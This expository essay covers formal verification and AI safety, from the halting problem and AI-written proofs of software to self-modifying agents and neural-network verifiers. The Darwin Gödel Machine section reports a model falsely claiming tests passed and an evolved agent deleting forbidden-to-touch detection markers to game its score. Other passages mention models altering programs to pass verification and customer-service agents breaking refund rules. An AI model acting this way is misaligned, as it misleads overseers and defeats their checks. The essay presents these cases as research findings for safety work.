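The same proof works for any property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have it and others don't. (If a program that runs forever without producing anything has the property, we apply the proof to the opposite property.) The theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 500 lines, or questions with a time limit, such as whether it stops within a thousand steps.

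A real computer has finite memory, so a search of all its states could in principle answer any of these questions. But the number of states a gigabyte of memory can be in is about 2 to the power of 8.6 billion, which is far too many to search.

### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*, apply this reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than people. They argue that containing it would require a procedure that decides whether running a given program would harm people. A program could first run T on *i* and then do something harmful. It would cause harm only if T stops, so a procedure that always recognised harmful programs would also solve the halting problem. They assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on data as complex as the state of the world.

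The proof is correct, but it rules out less than the title suggests. It shows that no procedure can approve every harmless program and reject every harmful one. A procedure can still approve only harmless programs if it rejects some harmless ones or gives no answer about them, and these may include few of the programs people actually want to run.

It is also sometimes possible to contain a program without predicting what it will do. The corridor robot enters a corridor only when it is empty, whatever program a user gives it. This works only if harm has to pass through something the engineers control, which is much less plausible for a superintelligence than for the robot. The serious difficulty with containing a superintelligence therefore lies in the system model, and it would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

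Melo, Maximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, reply that alignment is undecidable for arbitrary AIs, but engineers can choose which AIs to build. They propose building AIs from a finite set of operations already proved to be aligned, and requiring every AI to reach a final state after finitely many steps. Alignment would then be a property of the architecture, so nobody would have to test for it afterwards.

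Building systems for proof is good advice, but guaranteeing that a program halts helps less with proof than the title implies. Suppose a robot takes a number *n*, runs a user's program for *n* steps, and turns off the warning light if the program has stopped by then. The robot's own program always halts. But there is a value of *n* for which it turns off the light only if the user's program eventually stops, so whether such a value exists is undecidable. Limiting the size of the inputs would make the question decidable, though possibly very slow to answer.

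Most of the burden therefore falls on the proved operations, which need rules for combining them safely. For example, turning off a corridor's warning light and driving into the corridor are each harmless when it is empty, but doing both can lead to a collision.

### What worst-case hardness leaves open

A worst-case result describes the hardest problems of a given size, but not how common they are or whether anyone will encounter one. Testing whether a formula of propositional logic can be true is NP-complete, yet engineers routinely run programs that settle such questions about circuits with hundreds of thousands of variables. These programs exploit structure in the circuits that the hardest formulas mostly lack.

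The hardness results about propositional logic depend on the unproved assumption that P and NP differ, whereas the undecidability results hold without any assumption about how quickly problems can be solved.

The most important fact for guarantees is that checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A better way of finding proofs, even an unreliable one, therefore makes guarantees easier to obtain without weakening them. Software also differs from a random formula in that programmers usually have reasons to expect their code to work. A programmer whose code reads the tenth item of a list has normally made sure that the list has at least ten items, and a proof can follow the same reasoning.

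### What proofs about software used to cost

For decades, people had to write out this reasoning in full. The best-known case is seL4, the kernel (the central program) of an operating system. Its verification, completed in 2009, took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, so a person-year of work covered fewer than 450 lines. The proof took this much work even though the designers had kept the kernel small and limited the points at which it could be interrupted, partly to make the proof manageable.

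Gavran (2026) recalls in *The Case Against Formal Verification, 50 Years Later* that people long thought verification useful in niche cases at best. He attributes its new popularity mainly to AI coding. Engineers no longer fully understand the programs that AI agents write, so they need another source of assurance, and the same agents make proofs easier to produce.

### Proofs about 123 libraries

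Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest demonstration so far. Working with the verification company Theorem, Anthropic used its AI model Claude to prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. All of them belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests widely used software by *fuzzing*, or running it on huge numbers of machine-generated inputs to see whether it crashes.

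A fuzz test consists of a small program that passes whatever input it receives to the library. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, describes how the researchers turned these tests into proofs:

1. They compiled the code into instructions for RISC-V, a type of processor.
2. An automatic tool converted each fuzz test into a formal specification. The test tries many inputs, whereas the specification covers every input up to 64 MB.
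3. Claude wrote a proof for the proof checker Rocq that the compiled program meets the specification.

Nobody had to write a separate specification for each library. Theorem had avoided the same work in an earlier project, *lf-lean*, which translated material from Rocq into Lean. People defined once how to generate its specifications, so the human work stayed constant however many items the AI translated.

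According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs establish that each of 239 test programs exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmers wrote into the code). In a memory-safety error, a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. Attackers can often exploit these errors.

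The proofs run to about 180 million lines, or roughly 600,000 for a program of 18,000 instructions. There are more than 2 to the power of 500 million possible inputs below 64 MB, so trying each one could not have produced these guarantees. OpenNET reports that in the process Claude found and fixed hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow, a kind of memory-safety error, in the XML-reading library libexpat.

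This is about 900 times as much proof as seL4 needed, but the two efforts proved different things. The seL4 proof showed that the kernel does what a detailed specification requires. Claude's specification requires only that a library not crash, so a library can meet it and still give wrong answers.

Claude went further in two cases. It proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib format. It also wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python and proved that it follows a formal version of the rules of CPython, the standard implementation. To test whether these formal rules matched the real CPython, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs under both. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases. OpenNET describes the remaining disagreements, up to about 850, as known edge cases. The proof could not have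 revealed them because it covered only the formal rules, not CPython itself.

Anthropic's researchers also chose in advance to limit what the no-crash proofs cover. The proofs apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and only to the parts of each library that a test program calls. OpenNET lists threads (parts of a program that run at the same time), dynamic linking (loading libraries while a program runs) and misbehaving hardware among the risks the proofs don't cover. Most computers use other kinds of processor, and the same library compiled for one of those consists of different instructions, so it needs its own proof.

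Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presents what he believes is the first published proof to cover a whole Linux process running an ordinary compiled program for x86, the type of processor used in most laptops and servers. Experts guided the AI models that helped build the proof. Like Anthropic, Leip's team works on compiled code, so its results don't depend on the compiler being free of bugs.

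### Signal, and code that nobody simplified

In November 2026 Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove a more demanding set of properties. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) describes over three million lines of Lean proof showing that the messaging app Signal's core cryptographic protections hold in the compiled code, down to individual machine instructions. A program can meet a no-crash specification and still send every message to the wrong person, so these specifications had to describe what Signal is supposed to do.

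VPNLab's *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* (2026) reports that the proofs cover one-to-one messaging, including how two phones exchange keys and the "ratchet", which keeps changing the keys during a conversation. The proofs do not cover group chats, the phone apps, key generation or side channels, such as an attacker learning a secret from how long a calculation takes. They revealed no new flaws in the code they cover. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that DeepMind verified a small test program built around Signal's code, not the entire library.

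Engineers no longer have to simplify their code as much before they verify it. Lean's slides from June 2026 describe work at Microsoft on SymCrypt, a cryptographic library. The team verifies Rust code as its software engineers wrote it, with no special subset for verification, and adapts the proofs when the engineers rewrite the code to run faster on particular chips. Son Ho, a member of the team, said they were verifying code faster than they could write it.

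The premise that tools can check only small or regular system models is therefore false for ordinary software, at least as stated. A library with thousands of instructions and an astronomical number of possible inputs isn't small, and it doesn't consist of identical parts like a swarm of robots. Its code is regular in a looser sense, because it divides into functions and loops that each work for a reason someone can state, and a prover can deal with them one at a time. A more accurate premise would be that tools can check only systems whose good behaviour can be explained in manageable pieces. AI has made such explanations much easier to find and write down.

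### Why a learned agent is different

Keles (2026) observes in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people used to ask how to prove something and now ask what they can prove about it. For an agent controlled by a neural network, people can answer only part of that question with the methods that worked on libraries.

The software that runs the network is ordinary code that loads the weights, multiplies matrices and returns a result. A proof like those for the 123 libraries could plausibly show that it never crashes on any input up to some size. But the proof would hold for any weights of the right shape, whether they belong to a helpful agent or a dangerous one, so we couldn't use it to determine which we have.

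Proving anything about the agent's choices requires reasoning about its weights. A loop in libexpat has a purpose, and Claude could work out from the code why it never runs past the end of its input. Training adjusts billions of weights without producing an explanation of why they work, and nobody knows whether a short one exists. Even simple questions about what a network can output are NP-complete for common designs.

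Specifications are also harder to obtain for agents. A tool could generate 239 specifications from existing tests because "exits normally" means the same for every library, but no comparable set of tests exists for "doesn't mislead the user". The test programs also read one input and exit, and their environment is a processor and an operating system, whereas an agent keeps acting among people who respond to what it does.

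Still, much of any agent is ordinary software. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, discuss an experiment by Boris Cherny, who leads the coding agent Claude Code at Anthropic. He asked an AI model to formalise the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents), mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections, some for race conditions, the kind of timing error that stopped Remote Agent in 1999. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs, but don't think it shows that the toolkit is correct, because a proof covers only its own model and specification. They think writing those is now the bottleneck.

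## Guarantees for agents that learn or rewrite themselves

A proof about a program covers the version it was written for. When Microsoft's engineers rewrite part of SymCrypt, they can adapt the proof before they release the new version. An agent that learns changes its own behaviour while it works, perhaps many times a day and with no engineer present. Keeping a guarantee then requires either an original proof that covers every version the agent could become or a check on each new version before it acts.

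### A planner that refuses harmful plans

Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics (a call to arms)*, argued that society would reject autonomous agents unless researchers found a credible way to make them safe, and that the method had to be fast enough to use. In one example, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90%, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files.

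In "The First Law of Robotics", Weld and Etzioni considered requiring the agent to prove, in a general temporal logic, that each action was harmless, but thought this would take far too much computation. Instead they restricted what could count as harm. The constraint *dont-disturb*(C) forbids the agent to make C false where it was true at the start. To protect files, C could be "f has a copy on tape, or f still exists", for every file f. The agent need not repair damage that was already there. An agent that does nothing therefore satisfies all such constraints, so they can never contradict one another.

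Before adding an action to a plan, the planner works out when that action would break a constraint. For example, deleting the file paper.tex would break one if the file had no copy on tape. The planner can *evade* this problem by copying the file to tape first. If an action does harm only in some circumstances, the planner can *confront* the problem by preventing those circumstances. If neither works, it rejects the action and looks for another. Each test takes time proportional to the number of the action's effects times the size of the constraint. The planner may still have to search longer to find a harmless plan, and it may never stop if there isn't one.

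A weaker constraint, *restore*(C), lets the agent violate C temporarily as long as it restores C by the end, for example by compressing files again after searching them. A direct order overrides *restore* but not *dont-disturb*, so the agent refuses an order to free disk space if it can do so only by deleting files that have no backup.

This guarantee covers every plan the planner produces, so the agent can respond to requests that nobody foresaw and still respect the constraints. But Weld and Etzioni assumed that the agent knows the whole initial state, that its actions have fully predictable effects, and that nothing else changes the world. They also assumed that the descriptions of the actions are correct. An agent that learned those descriptions from experience might not notice that moving a file can overwrite another one, and the test would then pass a harmful plan.

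### Two rovers and a lander

*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2000) responded to Weld and Etzioni's call with a method for agents that change their own plans. Gordon illustrated the danger with an accident from 1991. During an electricity shortage in New York, the telephone company AT&T connected its own generators to the local grid, which overloaded the local supply. AT&T lost power and its regional network failed, which disrupted communications across the country and shut down air travel. People made that change, but Gordon expected software agents to make such changes increasingly often.

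In Gordon's main example, two rovers and a lander explore a planet. Rover F collects samples far away and delivers them to rover I, which takes them to the lander, L. Each has a plan in the form of a *finite automaton*, a set of states with rules for moving between them:

| Agent | States |
|---|---|
| F | collecting, delivering |
| I | receiving, delivering |
| L | transmitting to Earth, pausing, receiving |

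At every step, each agent chooses one of the actions that its state allows, observes what the others did, and moves to the next state that its rules give for that combination. Together the three plans have at most 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint states. Gordon required two properties:

1. I never delivers while L is transmitting.
2. Whenever F delivers, L eventually receives.

The first is a safety property and the second a liveness property. A model checker confirmed that the combined plan has both. The agents then go through this cycle:

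1. A designer writes the first plans, or a program evolves them in simulation.
2. The model checker checks the combined plan, and somebody repairs it if it fails.
3. The agents start work.
4. When something unexpected happens, an agent makes a small edit to its plan.
5. The agent with the most computing power combines the plans again and rechecks them. If a property fails, the agents try a different edit or repair the plan. Otherwise they carry on with the new one.

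Gordon left methods of repair to future work, so a failed check mostly means undoing the edit and trying another.

### Why deleting an action is safe

Suppose L's transmitter breaks, and L deletes "transmit" from its possible actions. Nobody needs to check the plans again, because deleting an action only removes traces. If every trace satisfied a property P before, the remaining traces still do. This holds for any property that we can check one trace at a time.

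A deletion preserves the second property even if it removes a step between F's delivery and L's reception, because it also removes every trace that used the step. Each remaining trace was possible before the deletion, so L still receives eventually in all of them. This argument relies on Gordon's definition of a trace as an infinite sequence of actions. If a deletion leaves the agents in a state where they can do nothing, the run stops and is not a trace, so the proof does not cover it. The learner therefore also has to make sure that the new plan is not useless.

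Adding an action creates new traces, which may not be in P. Redirecting a move can be just as dangerous. In the original plan, if L transmits while I is receiving, L goes to its receiving state next, ready for I's delivery. Suppose L edits this rule to stay in its transmitting state instead. If F delivers while I receives and L transmits, I moves on to delivering but L stays in its transmitting state. L may then transmit during the delivery, which breaks the first property. The second property fails too, because I's plan makes it keep delivering for as long as L transmits, and L's plan now allows it to transmit forever.

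This edit is less dangerous if the whole plan is a single automaton, because staying put doesn't make any new action possible. Gordon proved which edits are safe in each case:

| Edit | "Never" properties, single plan | "Eventually" properties, single plan | Separate plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete a move, or make its condition narrower | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Stay in the same state instead of moving | Safe | May fail | May fail |
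| Add a move, or make its condition wider | May fail | May fail | May fail |

The edits that are always safe can only reduce what the agents do, so an agent that learned only by deletion would keep its guarantee but could not acquire new skills.

### Checking again quickly

For the other edits, Gordon wrote *incremental* algorithms, which recheck only what an edit could have affected. One starts from the joint states where the edited rule applies, instead of from the beginning. Gordon tested it on three random automata with 45 states each, which together have 91,125 joint states. For "never" properties, combining and checking the plans took about 0.4 seconds from scratch but less than 0.002 seconds with the incremental method.

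A much faster algorithm handles only one kind of edit, in which an agent makes the condition on an existing move wider. It checks properties of the form "whenever *p* happens, *q* eventually happens". Suppose actions in a set *y* already caused the move, and the edit adds the actions in *z*. The algorithm asks two questions about this move and doesn't search the rest of the plan:

1. Does *z* include any action that counts as *p*? If so, it rejects the edit, because the new action might never get its response.
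2. Does every action in *y* count as *q*? If so, some traces may have relied on this move for their response, so every action in *z* has to count as *q* too.

If some action in *y* does not count as *q*, any response required in a trace that uses that action must occur elsewhere in the trace. The new actions lead to the same state, so any response required in traces that use them occurs there too.

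On the 45-state automata, the quick algorithm took about six millionths of a second, and a full recheck took 2,870 seconds. Gordon's reported speedup of half a billion times comes from this comparison. However, the full recheck also found every violation, an average of 12,553 per run, whereas the quick algorithm only accepted or rejected the edit. In other runs, where the edits caused no violations, a full recheck took 0.77 seconds. The quick algorithm is still much faster, but half a billion is an extreme case.

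Half of the quick algorithm's verdicts on these automata were also false alarms. A false alarm only makes the agent reject a harmless edit, so it doesn't make the agent less safe. With the quick algorithm, the agent can try many other edits in the time that one full recheck would take.

Gordon's agents can rearrange the moves in their plans, but the checker and the two properties stay the same. They also can't handle probabilities or deadlines, such as a requirement that L receive within an hour.

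### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes an agent that may rewrite any part of its own software, including the part that decides whether to rewrite it. The Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with its surroundings, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial software and whatever the designer knows about the surroundings. They also define a *utility function*, u, which measures the machine's expected performance over the rest of its life.

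The proof searcher proposes a rewrite and tries to prove this theorem about it:

u(make this rewrite now) > u(carry on with the current program)

The machine makes the rewrite as soon as it finds a proof. The right-hand side includes the value of the chance that the current program will find an even better rewrite later, so a proof shows that rewriting now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber calls such a rewrite globally optimal, assuming the axioms are consistent, but it is optimal only as measured by u. If u does not penalize some kind of harm, a provably better rewrite may cause more of it.

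Some useful rewrites should be easy to prove. Schmidhuber's example is doubling the speed of a subroutine in the proof searcher, which is clearly worth the brief time the rewrite takes. For harder cases, the searcher runs every possible proof-writing program, giving longer programs a smaller share of the time. With ten instructions to choose from, a program of 20 instructions gets about one part in 10²⁰ of the time. Schmidhuber proved that the method is as fast as possible up to a constant factor, but here that factor is around 10²⁰. The machine could in principle improve its own searcher, but it would first have to find a proof that the change is an improvement.

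Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove useful. He thought this was no great loss, because if there is no proof, "humans cannot do much either". But people improve software all the time without a proof, by trying changes and keeping the ones that work.

### The Löbian obstacle

An agent that acts on proofs has a further problem when its successor also acts on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this the *Löbian obstacle* in 2013, after a theorem the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

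Suppose the corridor robot takes an action only if it can prove in a theory T (a set of axioms and rules of inference) that the action is safe. One possible action is to hand control to a faster program that follows the same rule with the same theory.

1. The robot can't foresee exactly what a more capable successor will do, which is the Vingean uncertainty described earlier. It therefore has to prove in T that *whatever* the successor does will be safe.
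2. From the successor's code, it can prove that if the successor takes an action *a*, then T proves "*a* is safe".
3. To conclude that *a* really is safe, it needs the statement "if T proves that *a* is safe, then *a* is safe", for every possible *a*.
4. Löb's theorem shows that if T proves "if T proves φ, then φ", for any statement φ, then T also proves φ itself.
5. So if T proved the statement in step 3 for every action, it would prove that every action is safe, including driving into a person.

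A theory that proves this is no use for choosing actions, so a robot with a useful theory can't complete step 3.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let □φ mean "T proves φ", and suppose that T proves □φ → φ. If T includes basic arithmetic, we can construct a sentence ψ that T proves equivalent to □ψ → φ. In words, ψ is "if T proves this sentence, then φ".

- If T proves ψ, then it also proves □ψ → φ. It proves □ψ as well, because checking a proof is a finite calculation that T can describe. Together these give φ. T can formalise this whole argument, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
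- Combining this with □φ → φ shows that T proves □ψ → φ.
- But □ψ → φ is equivalent to ψ, so T proves ψ. It therefore proves □ψ too, and hence φ.

If φ is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, this gives Gödel's result that no consistent theory of this kind can prove its own consistency.

The obstacle doesn't show that the successor is dangerous. An engineer who believes that T proves only true statements can approve the successor immediately, but the robot can't derive that belief from T. The obstacle doesn't affect Gordon's rovers, because their new plans contain no proofs and their checker only searches finitely many states. But Schmidhuber says that in the Gödel machine, a proof of the target theorem automatically covers all later rewrites that the current one affects. If those rewrites also depend on proofs, the obstacle may prevent the machine from proving that they will be good.

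One partial workaround is for the robot to use a stronger theory than its successor. If the robot uses T plus the axiom that whatever T proves is true, it can approve a successor that uses T. That successor can approve only one with a still weaker theory, so a robot that starts ten levels up can approve ten generations this way. For people who only want to trust a proof checker, one level may be enough. In 2006 John Harrison used the proof checker HOL Light to verify a model of its own core. To make the version doing the proof stronger than the version being verified, he either added an axiom to the first or removed one from the second.

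Another approach replaces certainty with probability. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published *logical induction*, a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and comes to treat its own future estimates as reliable. The method is far too slow to use, and even a high probability from it would not be a formal guarantee.

The most practical solution is for the robot to keep control of the motors. The faster program proposes each action along with a proof that it is safe, and the robot checks the proof. This shows that the safety of that particular action follows from T, so the robot doesn't need the general statement in step 3. However, the old checker has to stay in place permanently, so this agent can't rewrite all of itself.

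### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with testing because they thought it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are improvements. For example, a new testing tool may help a coding agent or confuse it, depending on how its language model was trained. Their system tries out each change on a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks.

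The system begins with one coding agent, made up of a language model and Python code that lets the model run commands and edit files. The model never changes. In each of 80 rounds, the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies records of its attempts at the tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its own code. The new version joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

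On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the score rose from 20.0% for the first agent to 50.0% for the best one. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The gains held when Zhang and colleagues replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with the original agent scoring 19.0% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. The evolved agents had better editing tools and chose the best of several attempts at a problem.

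The best SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored lower than their own parents. Nobody could have proved in advance that these ancestors would lead to a better agent, so a Gödel machine would almost certainly have rejected them. Versions of the system that kept only the latest agent, or that never improved the agent making the changes, did worse.

The system lost any assurance about behaviour that the benchmark doesn't measure. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this in an experiment on false reports. The language model sometimes wrote that it had run tests and that they had passed, when it had not run anything. To detect this, the researchers had the agent's code insert markers whenever it really used a tool, and looked for imitations of those markers in the model's text. Then they let the system evolve agents that scored well on this measure. One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after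 only two modifications by removing the markers, which the instructions had forbidden, and the model's false reports continued undetected. Another agent made real progress on the problem and scored 1.67.

Requiring proof would not have prevented this. A Gödel machine whose utility function was the same score might well have proved that removing the markers would raise it. The mistake was to let the agent edit something the score relied on. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the scoring functions, and found this kind of cheating more common when the functions were visible, but the markers were in the agent's own code.

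The agents couldn't change certain other limits. They ran in a sandbox, which isolates programs from the rest of the computer, with strict time limits, and they had no control over how the system chose parents. The researchers found no sign of malicious behaviour. Later systems have continued in this direction, according to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026). The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses the performance of an agent's whole line of descendants to guide its evolution, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its own tools while it works on a task. Any check on an agent that changes itself mid-task has to be quick, which was Gordon's concern in 2000.

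### Learning behind a contract

Banerjee, Xu and Singh (2026), in *SEVerA*, combine a proof with unrestricted learning. Their agents are programs that call language models or other neural networks. The system builds an agent in three stages:

1. **Search.** A language model writes the agent's program in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. It gives every call to a model a *contract*, which is a formal condition on the output, and a *fallback*, which is ordinary code that produces an acceptable output without the model.
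2. **Verify.** The verifier proves that each fallback meets its contract. It also proves that the whole program meets the user's specification as long as every call returns something that meets its contract. If either proof fails, the language model gets the error message and tries again.
3. **Learn.** Training adjusts the weights of the models inside the agent to improve its performance.

When the agent runs, a wrapper checks each output against the contract. If an output fails, the wrapper queries the model again, and it uses the fallback if the model still doesn't produce an acceptable output. In the corridor, a neural network could choose the robot's speed. The contract would require a speed of zero whenever the sensor detects a person, and the fallback would be zero. The proof in the second stage holds for every setting of the weights, so training can't invalidate it. *Shields* for reinforcement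 learning, which block a learning agent's unsafe actions, use a similar idea.

Banerjee and colleagues report no violations of the specification on any task, as their theorem requires. The agents also performed better than the alternatives:

| Task | SEVerA | Best alternative reported |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the notes that Dafny needs to verify a program (HumanEvalDafny) | 97.0% | 86.9% |
| Turning word problems into mathematical expressions (GSM-Symbolic) | 66.0% | 44.7%, for methods that restrict the model's output as it writes |

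On a third test, in which agents handle airline customers' requests, SEVerA resolved 52.6% of the requests using Qwen3-8B, a small language model. It did better than a rival constrained agent that used the much stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5. In customer-service tasks like this, unconstrained agents had broken rules, such as those on refunds, in 65% to 76% of interactions.

Restricting an agent can make it more successful. On the Dafny task, language models sometimes cheat by changing the program to make it easier to verify. The contract requires the original program to remain intact, so the wrapper rejects these answers and the model tries again. A changed program would have failed the task anyway, so the contract rules out no successful answers. A contract will probably help less when it forbids something useful for the task. A fallback may also satisfy the contract without being useful. Returning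 the Dafny program without any notes, for example, would keep it intact but leave it unverified. Similarly, the agent handling airline requests broke none of the rules but left nearly half of the requests unresolved.

### Editing rules and freezing them

When a learned controller consists of a short list of rules, engineers can inspect and repair it directly. *Verification of Adaptive Agentic Controllers through Finite Rule Revision* (Garrone, 2026) proposes a procedure that matches each type of failure to a fixed set of edits: adding a rule, deleting one or changing which rule takes priority. This supplies part of the repair step that Gordon left open. After each repair, the procedure reruns the controller in simulations that were not used to choose the edit.

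Garrone tested the procedure on a simulated business that manages its stock with limited money. Some failures came from a lack of resources, and no single edit could fix them. Some repairs helped a little, but the procedure rejected them because they broke other limits. In the remaining case, orders fluctuated wildly because someone had removed a rule that smoothed them, and one edit fixed the problem. Rejecting repairs that cause new trouble is valuable, but Garrone's test used sample runs, which only give evidence that a repair works. Gordon's model checker would have covered every trace of the system model.

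*Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems* (2026) describes a way to get guarantees for similar rules. A language model writes the list of rules, and PRISM, a model checker for systems that involve chance, checks it. If a check takes longer than 15 minutes, the rules count as unverified. The system freezes the list before using it, so the rules can respond to changing conditions but can't be rewritten. The guarantees are probabilistic, so unlike S ⊨ P, they can allow for rare failures.

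### Does adapting make an agent less safe?

Let θ stand for everything that learning can change, and S(θ) for the resulting system model. If S(θ) ⊨ P for every possible θ, no amount of learning can break P. In SEVerA, θ includes every weight in every neural network that the agent calls, so the agent can still learn a great deal. Engineers can therefore make an agent more adaptive without making it less safe, as far as P is concerned. This weakens the third premise of the argument that formal guarantees reduce richness of behaviour, because engineers don't need a small or regular model of a learned part if their proof holds whatever that part does.

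The result holds only if changes to θ cannot alter anything the proof relies on. L's edited rule broke both properties because I's plan depended on L being ready to receive. The Darwin Gödel Machine's false reports went undetected because the agent could edit the markers. In the corridor, the robot can safely learn any route, but the proof fails if it also learns to switch off the warning light.

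Learning can also make an agent more dangerous without violating P, because the agent searches for new behaviour and may find some that its designers forgot to forbid. Suppose P forbids a robot to enter an occupied corridor but not to block the fire exit. A robot with a fixed route that never passes the exit won't block it. A robot that learns to save time may start leaving parcels there because it is convenient, and it would still satisfy P.

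On the other hand, an agent that can't adapt may become less safe as conditions change. If the robot's brakes wear out and it can't learn to slow down earlier, the system model is no longer accurate and the proof no longer ensures safety. Gordon's lander could drop a broken transmitter from its plan and keep both guarantees, so adapting made it more useful without making it less safe.

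## Proofs about neural networks that act

SEVerA's guarantee holds for every setting of the weights, so nobody has to look inside its networks. But some specifications concern a choice the network itself makes, such as which way an aircraft should turn. Proving that a network meets them requires reasoning about its weights, which Hatfield-Dodds called completely intractable. Researchers have still produced such proofs for networks far too large for a person to follow, provided the specification is narrow enough.

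### A network with two units

Most of this work concerns networks made of *ReLU* units. A ReLU unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, use a network with one input, *x*, and two such units as an example. It computes:

- h₁ = max(0, x)
- h₂ = max(0, −x)
- y = h₁ + h₂

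Suppose the corridor robot has drifted *x* metres from the middle, where *x* ranges from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and *y* is how hard it brakes. We want to prove that *y* never exceeds 1, which is full braking.

One method is to split the problem into cases. Each unit is either on, passing its total through, or off. Once we fix which units are on, only simple algebra remains:

| h₁ | h₂ | When this happens | y |
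|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x from 0 to 1 | x, so at most 1 |
| off | on | x from −1 to 0 | −x, so at most 1 |
| on | on | only x = 0 | 0 |
| off | off | only x = 0 | 0 |

This proves the property, but each extra unit doubles the number of cases, because it can be on or off in each existing case. A network with 300 units has 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Another method is to calculate bounds. Since *x* lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1, so *y* lies between 0 and 2. This bound is true but too weak, because it allows both units to reach 1 together, which would require *x* to be 1 and −1 at once. Writing the bounds in terms of *x* gives a tighter result. Over this range, h₁ is at most (1 + x)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2. Adding these cancels the *x* terms and gives y ≤ 1, without splitting into cases.

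In larger networks the bounds are often too loose, so verifiers combine the two methods in *branch and bound*. They calculate bounds first, and if these don't settle the question, they split one unit or one range of inputs and calculate again. Here, splitting at *x* = 0 would make even the crude bounds sufficient. If *x* is between 0 and 1, h₂ is zero and *y* is at most 1, and the other half works the same way.

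### Steering aircraft apart

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Engineers had trained 45 small networks, totalling less than 3 MB, to replace the system's table of more than 2 GB, which listed the best advice for each situation. Each network has 300 ReLU units. It takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five options: "clear of conflict" (carry on), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right.

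Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. It first allows a unit's output to differ from the value its input should produce, then repairs these mismatches one at a time. It splits a unit into cases only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to resolve the rest.

The results were mixed:

- When an intruder is directly ahead, the networks never advise "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved two versions of this for all 42 networks it tested, in about 11 hours altogether.
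- When an intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the right side of a threshold. Reluplex proved this for 41 networks in about 110 hours and ran out of time on the other four.
- In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option. This was false for at least 35 networks. The researchers later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice.
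- When the aircraft are far apart vertically and the last advice was "weak left", the network advises either that or "clear of conflict". Reluplex found an input where one network broke this rule and disagreed with the original table, so its designers planned to retrain it.

These proofs cover only the network's advice. Showing that aircraft which follow the advice don't collide would require combining the proofs with a model of how aircraft move, as Katz and colleagues suggested. They also used rounded arithmetic for speed and checked that the errors stayed small, but acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

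They also proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, by turning logical formulas into networks. Take a formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", with 1 for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU unit can evaluate a clause with terms q₁, q₂ and q₃:

1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 otherwise. "Not c" is 1 − c. The network adds up the values of all *n* clauses, so its output can reach *n* only if some assignment makes the whole formula true. Extra units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A fast method for finding what any ReLU network can output would therefore also be a fast way to test whether any formula can be made true. As with formulas, this does not show how hard it will be to check the networks that people actually train.

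### The 2026 competition

The aircraft networks have since become easy to verify. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three verifiers answered all 186 questions about them, including those that Reluplex had failed to answer, with a limit of about two minutes each. The winner, α,β-CROWN, usually took less than three seconds. It combines branch and bound with bounds like (1 + x)/2, which it calculates on graphics processors. Two researchers directed an AI coding agent for two months to write the runner-up, Vibecheck.

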